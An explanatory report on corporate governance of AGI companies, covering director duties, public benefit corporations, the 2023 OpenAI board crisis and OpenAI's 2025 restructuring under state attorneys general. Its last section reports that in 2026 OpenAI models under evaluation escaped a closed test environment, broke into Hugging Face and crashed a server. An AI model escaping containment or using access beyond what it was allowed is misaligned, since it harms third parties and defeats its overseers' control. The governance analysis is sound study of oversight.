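# Corporate Governance and the Political Economy of AGI Development as Policy Levers

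## How companies are controlled and what makes a lever

Corporate governance is the set of rules, contracts and habits that determine who runs a company, in whose interest, and who can replace them. Political economy is the study of how money, power and organised interests shape decisions and the rules that govern them. Both matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people, because a handful of companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. Directors and executives at these companies decide how long to test a model before release, how much to spend on safety research and when to hold a system back. Some of those decisions are regulated, but the rest depend on who holds power in and around the company.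 Founders, investors and legislators can all change who holds that power.

### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders put money into a corporation in exchange for shares. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the managers who run the business from day to day. American startups typically incorporate in Delaware, where the law makes the board responsible for long-term strategy and for hiring and firing executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide. Shareholders decide directly on only a few matters. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) lists the main ones: electing directors, changing the corporate charter and approving a merger.

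A share usually carries two kinds of rights. Control rights are legal powers to make decisions or choose who makes them, such as votes, board seats and vetoes. Cash-flow rights are claims on the company's profits and value. Lawyers can separate the two so that different people hold them. Suppose a charitable foundation owns 5 percent of a company's shares, and the charter lets it appoint three of the five directors. Outside investors own 75 percent and appoint the other two. Employees own 20 percent and appoint none. The board is considering a six-month delay to test a product further, which would reduce the company's value by $1 billion. The foundation's three directors can order the delay without the investors' consent, even though the foundation would lose $50 million and the investors $750 million.

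Few startups look like that. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, normally ask for board seats to reduce their risk. They also take preferred shares, which carry privileges that founders' and employees' shares lack. One is the right to be paid first when the company is sold. An investor who paid $200 million for 30 percent of a company can typically take either its $200 million back or 30 percent of the sale price. If the company sells for $300 million, the investor takes the $200 million and everyone else shares the remaining $100 million. If it sells for $2 billion, the investor takes its 30 percent, which is $600 million. Founders also give up control as they raise money. According to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), they begin with the whole board, share it after a few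 rounds of funding, and may end up in a minority. Investors can often veto major decisions well before then.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those the company serves. The duty of care requires them to review important information critically before making a decision. The duty of loyalty forbids them to use their position for personal gain or to break the law for profit. They must also make good-faith efforts to see that the company complies with regulations, so a safety statute that binds the company becomes part of each director's own duty.

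Judges rarely ask whether a board made a good decision. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors without a conflict of interest acted properly, and it lets their decision stand if they made it in good faith and with due care, even if the result was bad. To show a lack of care, a plaintiff must prove gross negligence, and even then, according to the State of Delaware, a company's charter may spare directors from paying damages. In the speech *Back to Basics* (2026), Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's corporate court, defends the rule on the grounds that judges lack business training and that directors who feared a lawsuit over every failed bet would stop taking risks. The rule protects a product launch that looks reckless as much as a cautious delay, provided the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest.

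For whom the directors must act depends on the company's legal form.

| | Nonprofit | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Delaware public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must pursue | The organisation's stated mission | Long-term value for shareholders, within the law | A balance between shareholders' money, the people the company affects and a stated public benefit |
| When they may put safety before profit | When the mission calls for it | When they judge that it pays shareholders in the long run | When they judge that the balance calls for it |
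| Who can take them to court over the purpose | Chiefly the state attorney general | Shareholders | Shareholders above a minimum holding |

In an ordinary corporation, the interests of employees, customers and the public are, in Will's words, "a means, but not an end". Will argues that this keeps boards accountable. A board that could defend any decision by pointing to some group that gained from it would answer to nobody, and a court could no longer tell misconduct from a trade-off. On this view, directors should make money within limits set by environmental, labour and consumer law.

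That leaves directors more room for caution than it might seem. An unsafe product can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and tighter regulation, so a director can honestly favour safety as good business. Weiss points out that a shareholder who sued would have to show bad faith or an utterly irrational decision, and that some scholars think such a suit is hopeless unless the directors openly admit to sacrificing shareholders' wealth. Directors have less room when the owners are about to sell the company for cash, because those owners won't benefit from any long-run return on caution, and directors generally have to seek the best deal for them.

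### The public benefit corporation and its enforcement

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's business, which took this form in October 2025 and is controlled by a nonprofit. Directors of a PBC do not have to present every precaution as profitable, and their balancing duty, as written, makes no exception for a sale of the company.

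The duty is hard to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such, so someone harmed by the company's product cannot sue over the balance the board struck. Only shareholders can, and only if they own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Plaintiffs suing a private PBC worth $500 billion would therefore need $10 billion of stock, but only $2 million, or 0.0004 percent of the company, if it were listed.

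Plaintiffs who clear the threshold face a standard much like the business judgment rule. The board wins if its decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Weiss finds no reported Delaware case in which shareholders tried to enforce a PBC's mission. Shareholders also get little information. The company must report to them on its public benefit every two years, stating the board's objectives, its standards of measurement, the facts and an assessment. But the board picks the standards and need not publish the report.

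Founders can make a PBC's obligations stricter. The Delaware Code lets a charter or bylaws require public reports, more frequent reports or an outside certifier, and a charter can treat directors' failure to balance the required interests as a breach of their duty of loyalty. Founders of any corporation can also write vetoes over particular decisions into its charter, so Weiss thinks the PBC form adds little. It may help if a veto holder uses that power at shareholders' expense. Weiss concedes that in an ordinary corporation, a profit-minded shareholder might challenge such an arrangement as a breach of the directors' duty. Directors of a PBC could respond that the law requires them to weigh more than profit.

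State attorneys general oversee nonprofits and can enforce their missions, but they do not oversee PBCs in the same way. Weiss quotes the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who describe this enforcement as often weak, with few resources and infrequent action.

### Formal control and real control

People can have formal control of a company, the legal right to decide, without having real control, the practical ability to make their decisions take effect and last. This happens mainly because they lack information or depend on others.

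Aghion and Tirole built a model of the first. A superior, such as a board, learns which project suits it best with probability E. A subordinate, such as the management, learns the same about its own interests with probability e. An informed board picks its favourite project and gains B. An uninformed board approves whatever an informed management suggests, because a blind choice could be worse, and gains on average only αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the two sides' interests agree. Before the cost of its own research, the board can expect

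EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If a part-time board has E = 0.2 and management has e = 0.8, the board makes its own choice 20 percent of the time. Management in effect chooses 64 percent of the time, and in the remaining 16 percent neither side knows enough to act. With α = 0.5, the board's expected payoff is 0.52B, even though it holds the right to decide in every case. The board could raise E by studying harder, but managers who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects, so e falls. Overload and urgency, both common at a company racing its rivals to release a model, push real control further down the hierarchy.

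Investors, suppliers and founders can have power over even a fully informed board if the company depends on them. Venture capitalists invest in stages, so a company that is running out of cash has to listen to them whatever its charter says. Suppliers of computing power have similar influence, as do founders whose departure would cause talented staff and investors to leave. Weiss gives an example with a mission guardian, a person or body without a financial stake that holds power over a company to protect its purpose. The guardian wants only what is best for society. The company's product has a net social value of 5, which a safety feature would raise to 15. The sole investor threatens to cut off funding unless the company releases the product at once, without the feature. If the company closes, society gets 0. The guardian gives in because 5 is better than 0, and society loses the 10 that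 the feature would have added. If the product were instead worth −5 without the feature and 5 with it, the guardian would let the company close, and society would lose the 5 that the safer product would have provided.

So a guardian can give way without being corrupt or weak. The example assumes that the investor's threat is credible. An investor that closes the company also destroys its own stake, and a company that other backers are eager to fund can ignore the threat. Weiss replies that one investor's refusal alarms the others. Weiss's practical test is which of the company's backers, suppliers and staff is most indispensable to its survival.

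### Conflict and competence

A person with real control may still use it badly, either because they want the wrong thing or because they judge badly. *Principal Costs* (Goshen and Squire, 2017) calls the resulting losses conflict costs and competence costs. In its example, Mark has savings but knows nothing about shares. If he invests the money himself, he will make honest mistakes. If he hires Peggy, an expert, she will make fewer mistakes, but she may be lazy or take some of the money. If he keeps the right to fire her, his ignorance becomes a problem again, because he cannot tell after a bad year whether she was unlucky or did bad work, so he may keep a fraud or fire a brilliant manager.

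Moving control from one party to another therefore exchanges one set of costs for another. Goshen and Squire conclude that the best arrangement differs from firm to firm, and that lawmakers should let firms choose unless there is a clear market failure. That exception is important here because they count only losses to the firm's value as costs, which leaves out harm to outsiders, the textbook market failure.

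Weiss puts society in Mark's position. Giving power to mission guardians should lower conflict costs, since they have no shares to protect, but it may raise competence costs, since founders know the technology better. A guardian who wrongly suspects the founders may block a safe and useful product. How much the founders' technical knowledge matters depends on the risk. Anyone can see the danger in an AI system that controls nuclear missiles, but preventing it takes technical skill. A music recommender is simple to understand, but foreseeing its effect on culture takes a different kind of knowledge. The argument that founders know better is strongest for a young startup, where the product exists mostly in their heads. In a company with thousands of employees, the chief executive also relies on other people's reports, which directors can request too.

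The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. Such a committee could tell directors more about the risks, but it would do little to change the decisions of directors who already understand the risks and care more about the money.

### Why AGI strains the arrangement

Corporate law relies on shareholders to discipline a company because they gain and lose with it, but this works poorly when the largest losses fall on other people. Suppose a release by a company worth $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. Outsiders face an expected loss of nearly $100 billion, while shareholders, who can lose only the value of their shares, face one of $5 billion. If the release would earn them $10 billion, it looks like a good bet. Investors with holdings across the whole economy would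 bear more of the damage. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a case about Meta, a shareholder asked Delaware's corporate court to hold directors to the interests of such investors. The court thought the case for a new duty "far from clear", but observed that Delaware law was flexible enough to reach the same result another way. The cost of development also makes it hard for AI companies to limit investors' influence. Weiss reports that Anthropic raised $580 million in its second major funding round, in 2022, when the median for that stage was $23 million. In 2023, deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7 percent of the capital going into generative AI startups worldwide. Many of those investors also sell computing power or want the technology for themselves, so they have reasons besides the share price to press for speed.

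### Levers

A lever is a point where an identifiable actor can change what a company does about safety. Board seats, supply contracts, licences and threats to resign can all be levers. Five questions show how strong a lever is.

1. Who holds the power? The answer should be a person or body that can act, with a known procedure for acting.
2. What triggers it? Some powers are always available, and others wait for a vote, a breach or a funding round.
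3. What does the holder know? A holder who learns of a risk after the release can only punish.
4. What does using it cost the holder? An investor who cuts off funding may lose the investment, and an employee who resigns loses a salary.
5. Who can undo it? Someone with more formal or real control may reverse the decision, or replace the person who made it.

A shareholder suit to enforce the purpose of a public benefit corporation (PBC) shows what can limit a lever. Only shareholders above the ownership threshold can sue, and only over a board decision that arguably fails to balance the interests the law requires it to weigh. They rely on what the company tells them every two years and on press reports. They pay the lawyers, and a victory for the public may lower the value of their own shares. The suit fails if the judge finds that the directors were informed and disinterested. Even if the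 board loses, it could make the same decision again with a better record of its deliberations. A board's power to dismiss the chief executive looks far stronger on paper, because the directors need no minimum shareholding or judge's permission and can act in an afternoon.

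## OpenAI's board fires its chief executive, November 2023

OpenAI's directors used that power on Friday 17 November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Much of the detail emerged from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Former directors, executives and Microsoft's chief executive gave evidence at the trial in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not settle why the board dismissed Altman or whether it was right to.

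### A board with all the votes

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 so that a for-profit subsidiary could raise capital, with capped returns for investors. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. In its statement on the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

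Microsoft was the largest investor and had pledged as much as $13 billion. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that this included $10 billion under a 2023 contract that also gave Microsoft greater rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and control rights were almost completely separate from cash-flow rights.

The board had six members that November, so four votes made a majority. Three members were company executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not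 seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and the majority was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

### From dismissal to return

Sutskever took his concerns to the three independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and did not send it to Altman because, he testified, Altman would have found a way to stop the discussions. On Thursday 16 November all four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

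On Friday the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned that evening. Three more people then left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, as SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported.

Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, and he believed that the directors wanted him back. Sutskever recalled that the board also had a call with Anthropic's leaders, probably on Saturday, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger and thought the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

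By Sunday Murati was trying to rehire Altman, who had come to OpenAI's headquarters. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. It stood by its decision to fire Altman in a statement, saying that his behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. The same day, Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

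On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed when Fox Business obtained the letter (*OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*). By the end of the day 747 had signed, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, after publicly apologising for his part in the dismissal. Venture capital investors were looking for legal ways to force the board to act.

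The remaining directors relented on Tuesday 21 November and agreed to reinstate Altman. The new board consisted of the technology executive Bret Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman formally resumed his job on 29 November, and OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board.

### What the staff and Microsoft could do

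The employees' threat to leave was powerful because OpenAI's value lay largely in people who knew how to build its models. The employees also risked unusually little by making it. Their letter said that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, and other companies were recruiting too. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay. Each new signature also made it less likely that anyone who left would have to do so without colleagues.

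We can't know how many signatories would have resigned, because the board gave in before they had to act. The letter said that they "may choose to resign", and then that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands. The 97 percent figure also doesn't measure confidence in Altman, because some people signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

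The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the firing, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to carry out its offer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft also had less to lose from OpenAI's collapse than an ordinary investor would, because it could have kept many of the people and already had rights to much of the technology. Nadella said publicly that week that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked at Microsoft.

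Employees had money at stake in OpenAI. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so for many employees this was a rare chance to get cash for theirs. OpenAI would not have fetched that price just after losing its leaders and researchers. Thrive also led the investors who were trying to bring Altman back. It is hard to say how many employees signed the letter because of the sale. Sutskever, who owned equity, testified that he was not worried about losing it.

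OpenAI trained and ran its models on hardware supplied by Microsoft, and no other source could have replaced it within days. Sutskever told the court that without funding "there is no big computer". Campbell said that OpenAI needed that much computing for commercial products but not necessarily for its mission. A board willing to run a small research institute might have managed with far less, though few researchers would have remained. Microsoft's hardware also made its job offer credible, since anyone who moved could continue the same kind of work, so Microsoft did not need to threaten to cut off OpenAI's access.

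Nadella had described Microsoft in a podcast interview as "below them, above them and around them", referring to OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, who left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023 and is the mother of four of Musk's children, testified that she took this to mean complete control. Nadella told the court that he was referring to the technology and Microsoft's ability to carry on if OpenAI collapsed. Even on his account, Microsoft was better placed than OpenAI to survive without the other.

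### The missing explanation

The board's Friday statement accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example, and its Sunday statement added little. Nadella, who had received no warning, testified that he asked directors for specifics, could not get clear answers and wondered whether "jealousies" were behind the decision. He had to choose between an executive he had worked with for years and an accusation he could not check, as did the employees, whose jobs were at stake.

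Murati was the ally the board most needed. She had complained to Altman in writing about his management in September 2022, and her evidence had helped persuade the directors. According to Toner, Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that her own support could do that. Toner was defending her own decision, and Murati's account differs. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

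The directors had some reason to say little. Detailed evidence would probably have exposed Murati as a source while she was running the company, and it might have led Altman to sue. But because they said little, others supplied the explanation. McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to describe "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The staff did repeat one remark by a director, and it made matters worse. When executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, a director (Toner, according to Sutskever) replied that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of a charity's purpose, but it sounded like indifference to employees who had heard no evidence against Altman, and they quoted it in their letter, which Business Today (2023) printed.

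### Was it about safety?

The new board asked the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which attributed the dismissal to "a breakdown in trust" between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. According to the summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

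WilmerHale had access to far more evidence than any outsider. But Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never published the full report. Zilis testified that this worried her more than anything else about the episode. Although the summary defended Altman, it also confirmed that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and Taylor said that the directors had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

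In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter write that the directors fired Altman "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". Some testimony supports this. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department saw no need for OpenAI's safety board to review a new model, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported that Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI". McCauley testified that directors increasingly doubted their ability to oversee the business just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

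Other testimony supports the opposite view. Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". Toner said a pattern of behaviour, rather than any one act, led to the firing. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He had relied on Murati and not checked with the company's lawyer. Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and blamed the disputes on misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

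The two explanations overlap more than the argument suggests. Toner described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut test for safety. Part-time directors therefore depend on what managers tell them. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a chief executive who withholds information lowers the board's chance of knowing enough to decide for itself. Directors could lose trust in Altman and conclude that they would not find out when a product was dangerous, without believing that any particular product was. This fits both the review's finding and the directors' testimony. That testimony provides no evidence for the popular story that the board was trying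 to stop a specific dangerous system.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument as a paid expert for Musk. If Altman had released a model without the required review and misled others about it, Schizer said, the board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove.

### Too little power, or power badly used

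The board may never have had the power its documents gave it. The directors had no shares to lose, and at least some of them were prepared to see the company fail. Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits". In Weiss's example, a guardian who thinks the product is harmful can resist an investor's threat by letting the company close. But Microsoft's offer meant that if OpenAI closed, much of its work would have continued inside an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit above it, so a director worried about safety had reason to give in.

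On the other reading, the directors had enough power but used it badly. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no notice, and did not complete an inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns. They did not foresee that the firing would destabilise the company. Sutskever, who had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. His memo suggested people the directors could talk to, but he did not recall any discussion of doing so. The directors also named an interim chief executive without securing her public support, and had to replace her within three days.

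The best evidence for the first reading is that Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, and both ended up asking for him back. Murati texted Altman on Sunday night that the board had explained all its reasons to her, so an explanation alone might not have persuaded the staff to stay. But both changed sides after the company had begun to collapse, and Murati objected to the process as well as the result. If the two of them had publicly supported the directors on Friday with a few documented examples, some of the 747 might have waited, and Nadella would have had a successor to work with.

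Seeking allies in advance was risky because any investor or executive the board told might warn Altman, as Sutskever feared. The directors could have reduced that risk by telling Nadella an hour before the announcement, with evidence, or by first ordering a formal inquiry that Altman could not easily stop. Neither step would have ended OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. The board probably lost its allies so quickly because it had prepared poorly. Once Microsoft had offered everyone a job, the board could not recover because OpenAI depended on the company.

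The board's formal control still won it some concessions in the settlement. The letter had demanded that every director resign, yet D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without their board seats, and Altman regained his only after the review. The new board later added a whistleblower hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a committee on the company's mission. The nonprofit kept legal control until the 2025 restructuring and retained it in modified form afterward.

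It is harder to establish whether OpenAI became safer or less safe. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can do harm by doing too much as well as too little. They think the firing may have left OpenAI less safe, partly because Sutskever and Murati later left to found competitors. Sutskever, however, testified that he left because he had a new idea better suited to a new company.

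## OpenAI's restructuring and the attorneys general, 2024 to 2026

Within a year of Altman's return, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The directors could not do this by a vote alone because the business belonged to a charity, and charities in the United States are supervised by state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California both examined the plan, and OpenAI replaced it with one that kept the nonprofit formally in charge.

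### Why two state officials had a say

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California law gives Bonta's office primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business there. Either official could have asked a court to block the deal without owning shares or proving a personal loss.

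Attorneys general often make little use of such powers, but Jennings and Bonta had more influence than usual because OpenAI was short of time. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing a cap on investors' profits within two years. A state's lawsuit might have taken up much of that period even if OpenAI won. OpenAI also wanted ordinary shares that it could later sell on a stock exchange, and a dispute over the charity's rights would have made them hard to sell. Jennings and Bonta could therefore obtain concessions by withholding their agreement.

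The attorneys general also had reasons to settle. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) lists a promise to stay in California among OpenAI's concessions, alongside those on safety and charitable assets. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year for the state's economy. Being able to move those elsewhere gives a company bargaining power.

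### The profit cap

Under the 2019 structure, investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed limit, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and later investors reportedly had lower limits. If an early investor's $10 million stake grew to $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. OpenAI said the cap was meant to ensure that most of the wealth from AGI reached everyone, and to make people more careful about safety by giving them less to gain from profit.

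Weiss doubts the second reason. A very high cap changes nothing, because investors don't expect to reach it. Even a low cap has little effect on a company that invests for other reasons, such as early access to technology or a market for its own products. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds that Weiss cites, only 11 percent put financial returns ahead of such aims.

A cap on investors' payouts can also make them favour haste. Suppose an investor whose payout is capped at $100 million must choose between releasing a product now and waiting to make it safer.

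| Investor's payout, in $ million | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes before the cap | 80 for certain | 200 or 0, equally likely |
| Average without a cap | 80 | 100 |
| Average with a cap of 100 | 80 | 50 |

Without the cap, the investor waits. The cap halves the good outcome but leaves the bad one unchanged, so the investor now prefers an immediate release.

In Weiss's own example, which uses smaller amounts, a company is worth $100 million. A safety feature has an even chance of raising that to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or lowering it to $90 million because of its cost. Someone who owns half the company, with no cap on their payout, gains $2.5 million on average from the feature. If their payout is capped at $50 million, they cannot gain and lose $2.5 million on average, so they have a financial reason to veto it.

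The argument shows that capped investors avoid gambles, but sometimes the gamble is to release early. If releasing now brought either 200 or nothing, and waiting brought a certain 80, the same cap would make the investor wait. A race to build AGI may look more like this, since the winner could earn an enormous amount and a reckless entrant could ruin itself. The effect also depends on the size of the cap. An owner capped at $5 million in Weiss's example gets $5 million whatever happens, so has no financial reason to oppose the feature. Weiss accepts that where profit and the public interest conflict, a cap low enough to matter brings investors somewhat closer to the public's side. Investors reportedly demanded that OpenAI remove its cap, which suggests that at least some of them thought it might one day cost them money.

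The 2025 restructuring gave all owners ordinary shares whose value can rise without limit, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company. That stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics, and the nonprofit can start spending the money now. In exchange, if OpenAI became worth far more than the old caps allowed for, the nonprofit would get about a quarter of the excess instead of all of it.

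### From the first plan to the October agreements

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports of a conversion, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. OpenAI published its proposal that December. Not For Private Gain recounts that a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have kept cash-flow rights but lost its control rights.

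In April 2025 a group of AI researchers and experts in law and finance, including three Nobel laureates, published the letter that gave the coalition its name. They asked both attorneys general to stop the conversion because it would remove most of the safeguards that OpenAI had called important to its charitable purpose. On 5 May OpenAI announced a revised plan, under which it would still create a PBC and reportedly remove the profit caps, but the nonprofit would stay in control. The company did not admit any legal fault, and in a letter to Bonta ten days later, answering a petition from critics, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

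Jennings's office attributes the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI was also facing public criticism and Musk's lawsuit, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. But OpenAI needed an assurance that the states would not object, and only Jennings and Bonta could give it. Bonta's office signed an agreement dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced hers the next day. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

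### What OpenAI agreed to

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N stock as well as its 26 percent stake. Class N carries the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

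The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists six kinds of decision that also need the Foundation's written approval, including changing the mission, selling the company and creating new shares with the right to vote for directors. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N stock. It must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens those rights.

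On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is much stricter than a PBC's usual balancing duty, but it has two weaknesses. The agreement doesn't define a safety or security issue, so directors could treat a launch date, for example, as a commercial question. And the mission, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, can justify speed as well as delay, since a director might sincerely believe that OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

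The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and a contract gives it an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the PBC. He may attend all its board meetings, however, and he receives all the information its directors do, which the directors who fired Altman were not guaranteed. OpenAI had already set out the committee's authority in September 2024. The agreements made that authority harder to withdraw, because the Foundation must now give Bonta advance notice of any material change.

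OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one Foundation director besides Kolter did not also sit on the company's board. It also promised to publish an annual report on its mission and to meet regularly with Bonta's staff. Neither side can end the California agreement without the other's consent, and a San Francisco court will hear any dispute over it.

Some critics thought none of this would change who really ran the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board had arguably tried to do so in 2023 but had to reverse itself within days.

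### The first year

The best evidence against Weissman comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had held up other models, and he recalled no pushback. The dates of the two delays and the reasons for them are not public, so either may have come before the restructuring. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra cannot be one of them, because OpenAI decided on it four months after he testified.

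A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. These were safety decisions, and the committee's remit covers development as well as release. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the attack. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation, and Bonta's office opened its own.

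Not For Private Gain treats the episode as a possible breach of the mission-only rule. That goes further than the public evidence, because a bad decision doesn't show a financial motive. The staff may have misjudged the danger. In Goshen and Squire's terms, the rule reduces conflict costs, but this may have been a competence cost. Better-informed overseers would do more to prevent such mistakes, but the committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in testimony whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, which the agreements do not require. He said that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", without mentioning the oversight required by the agreements.

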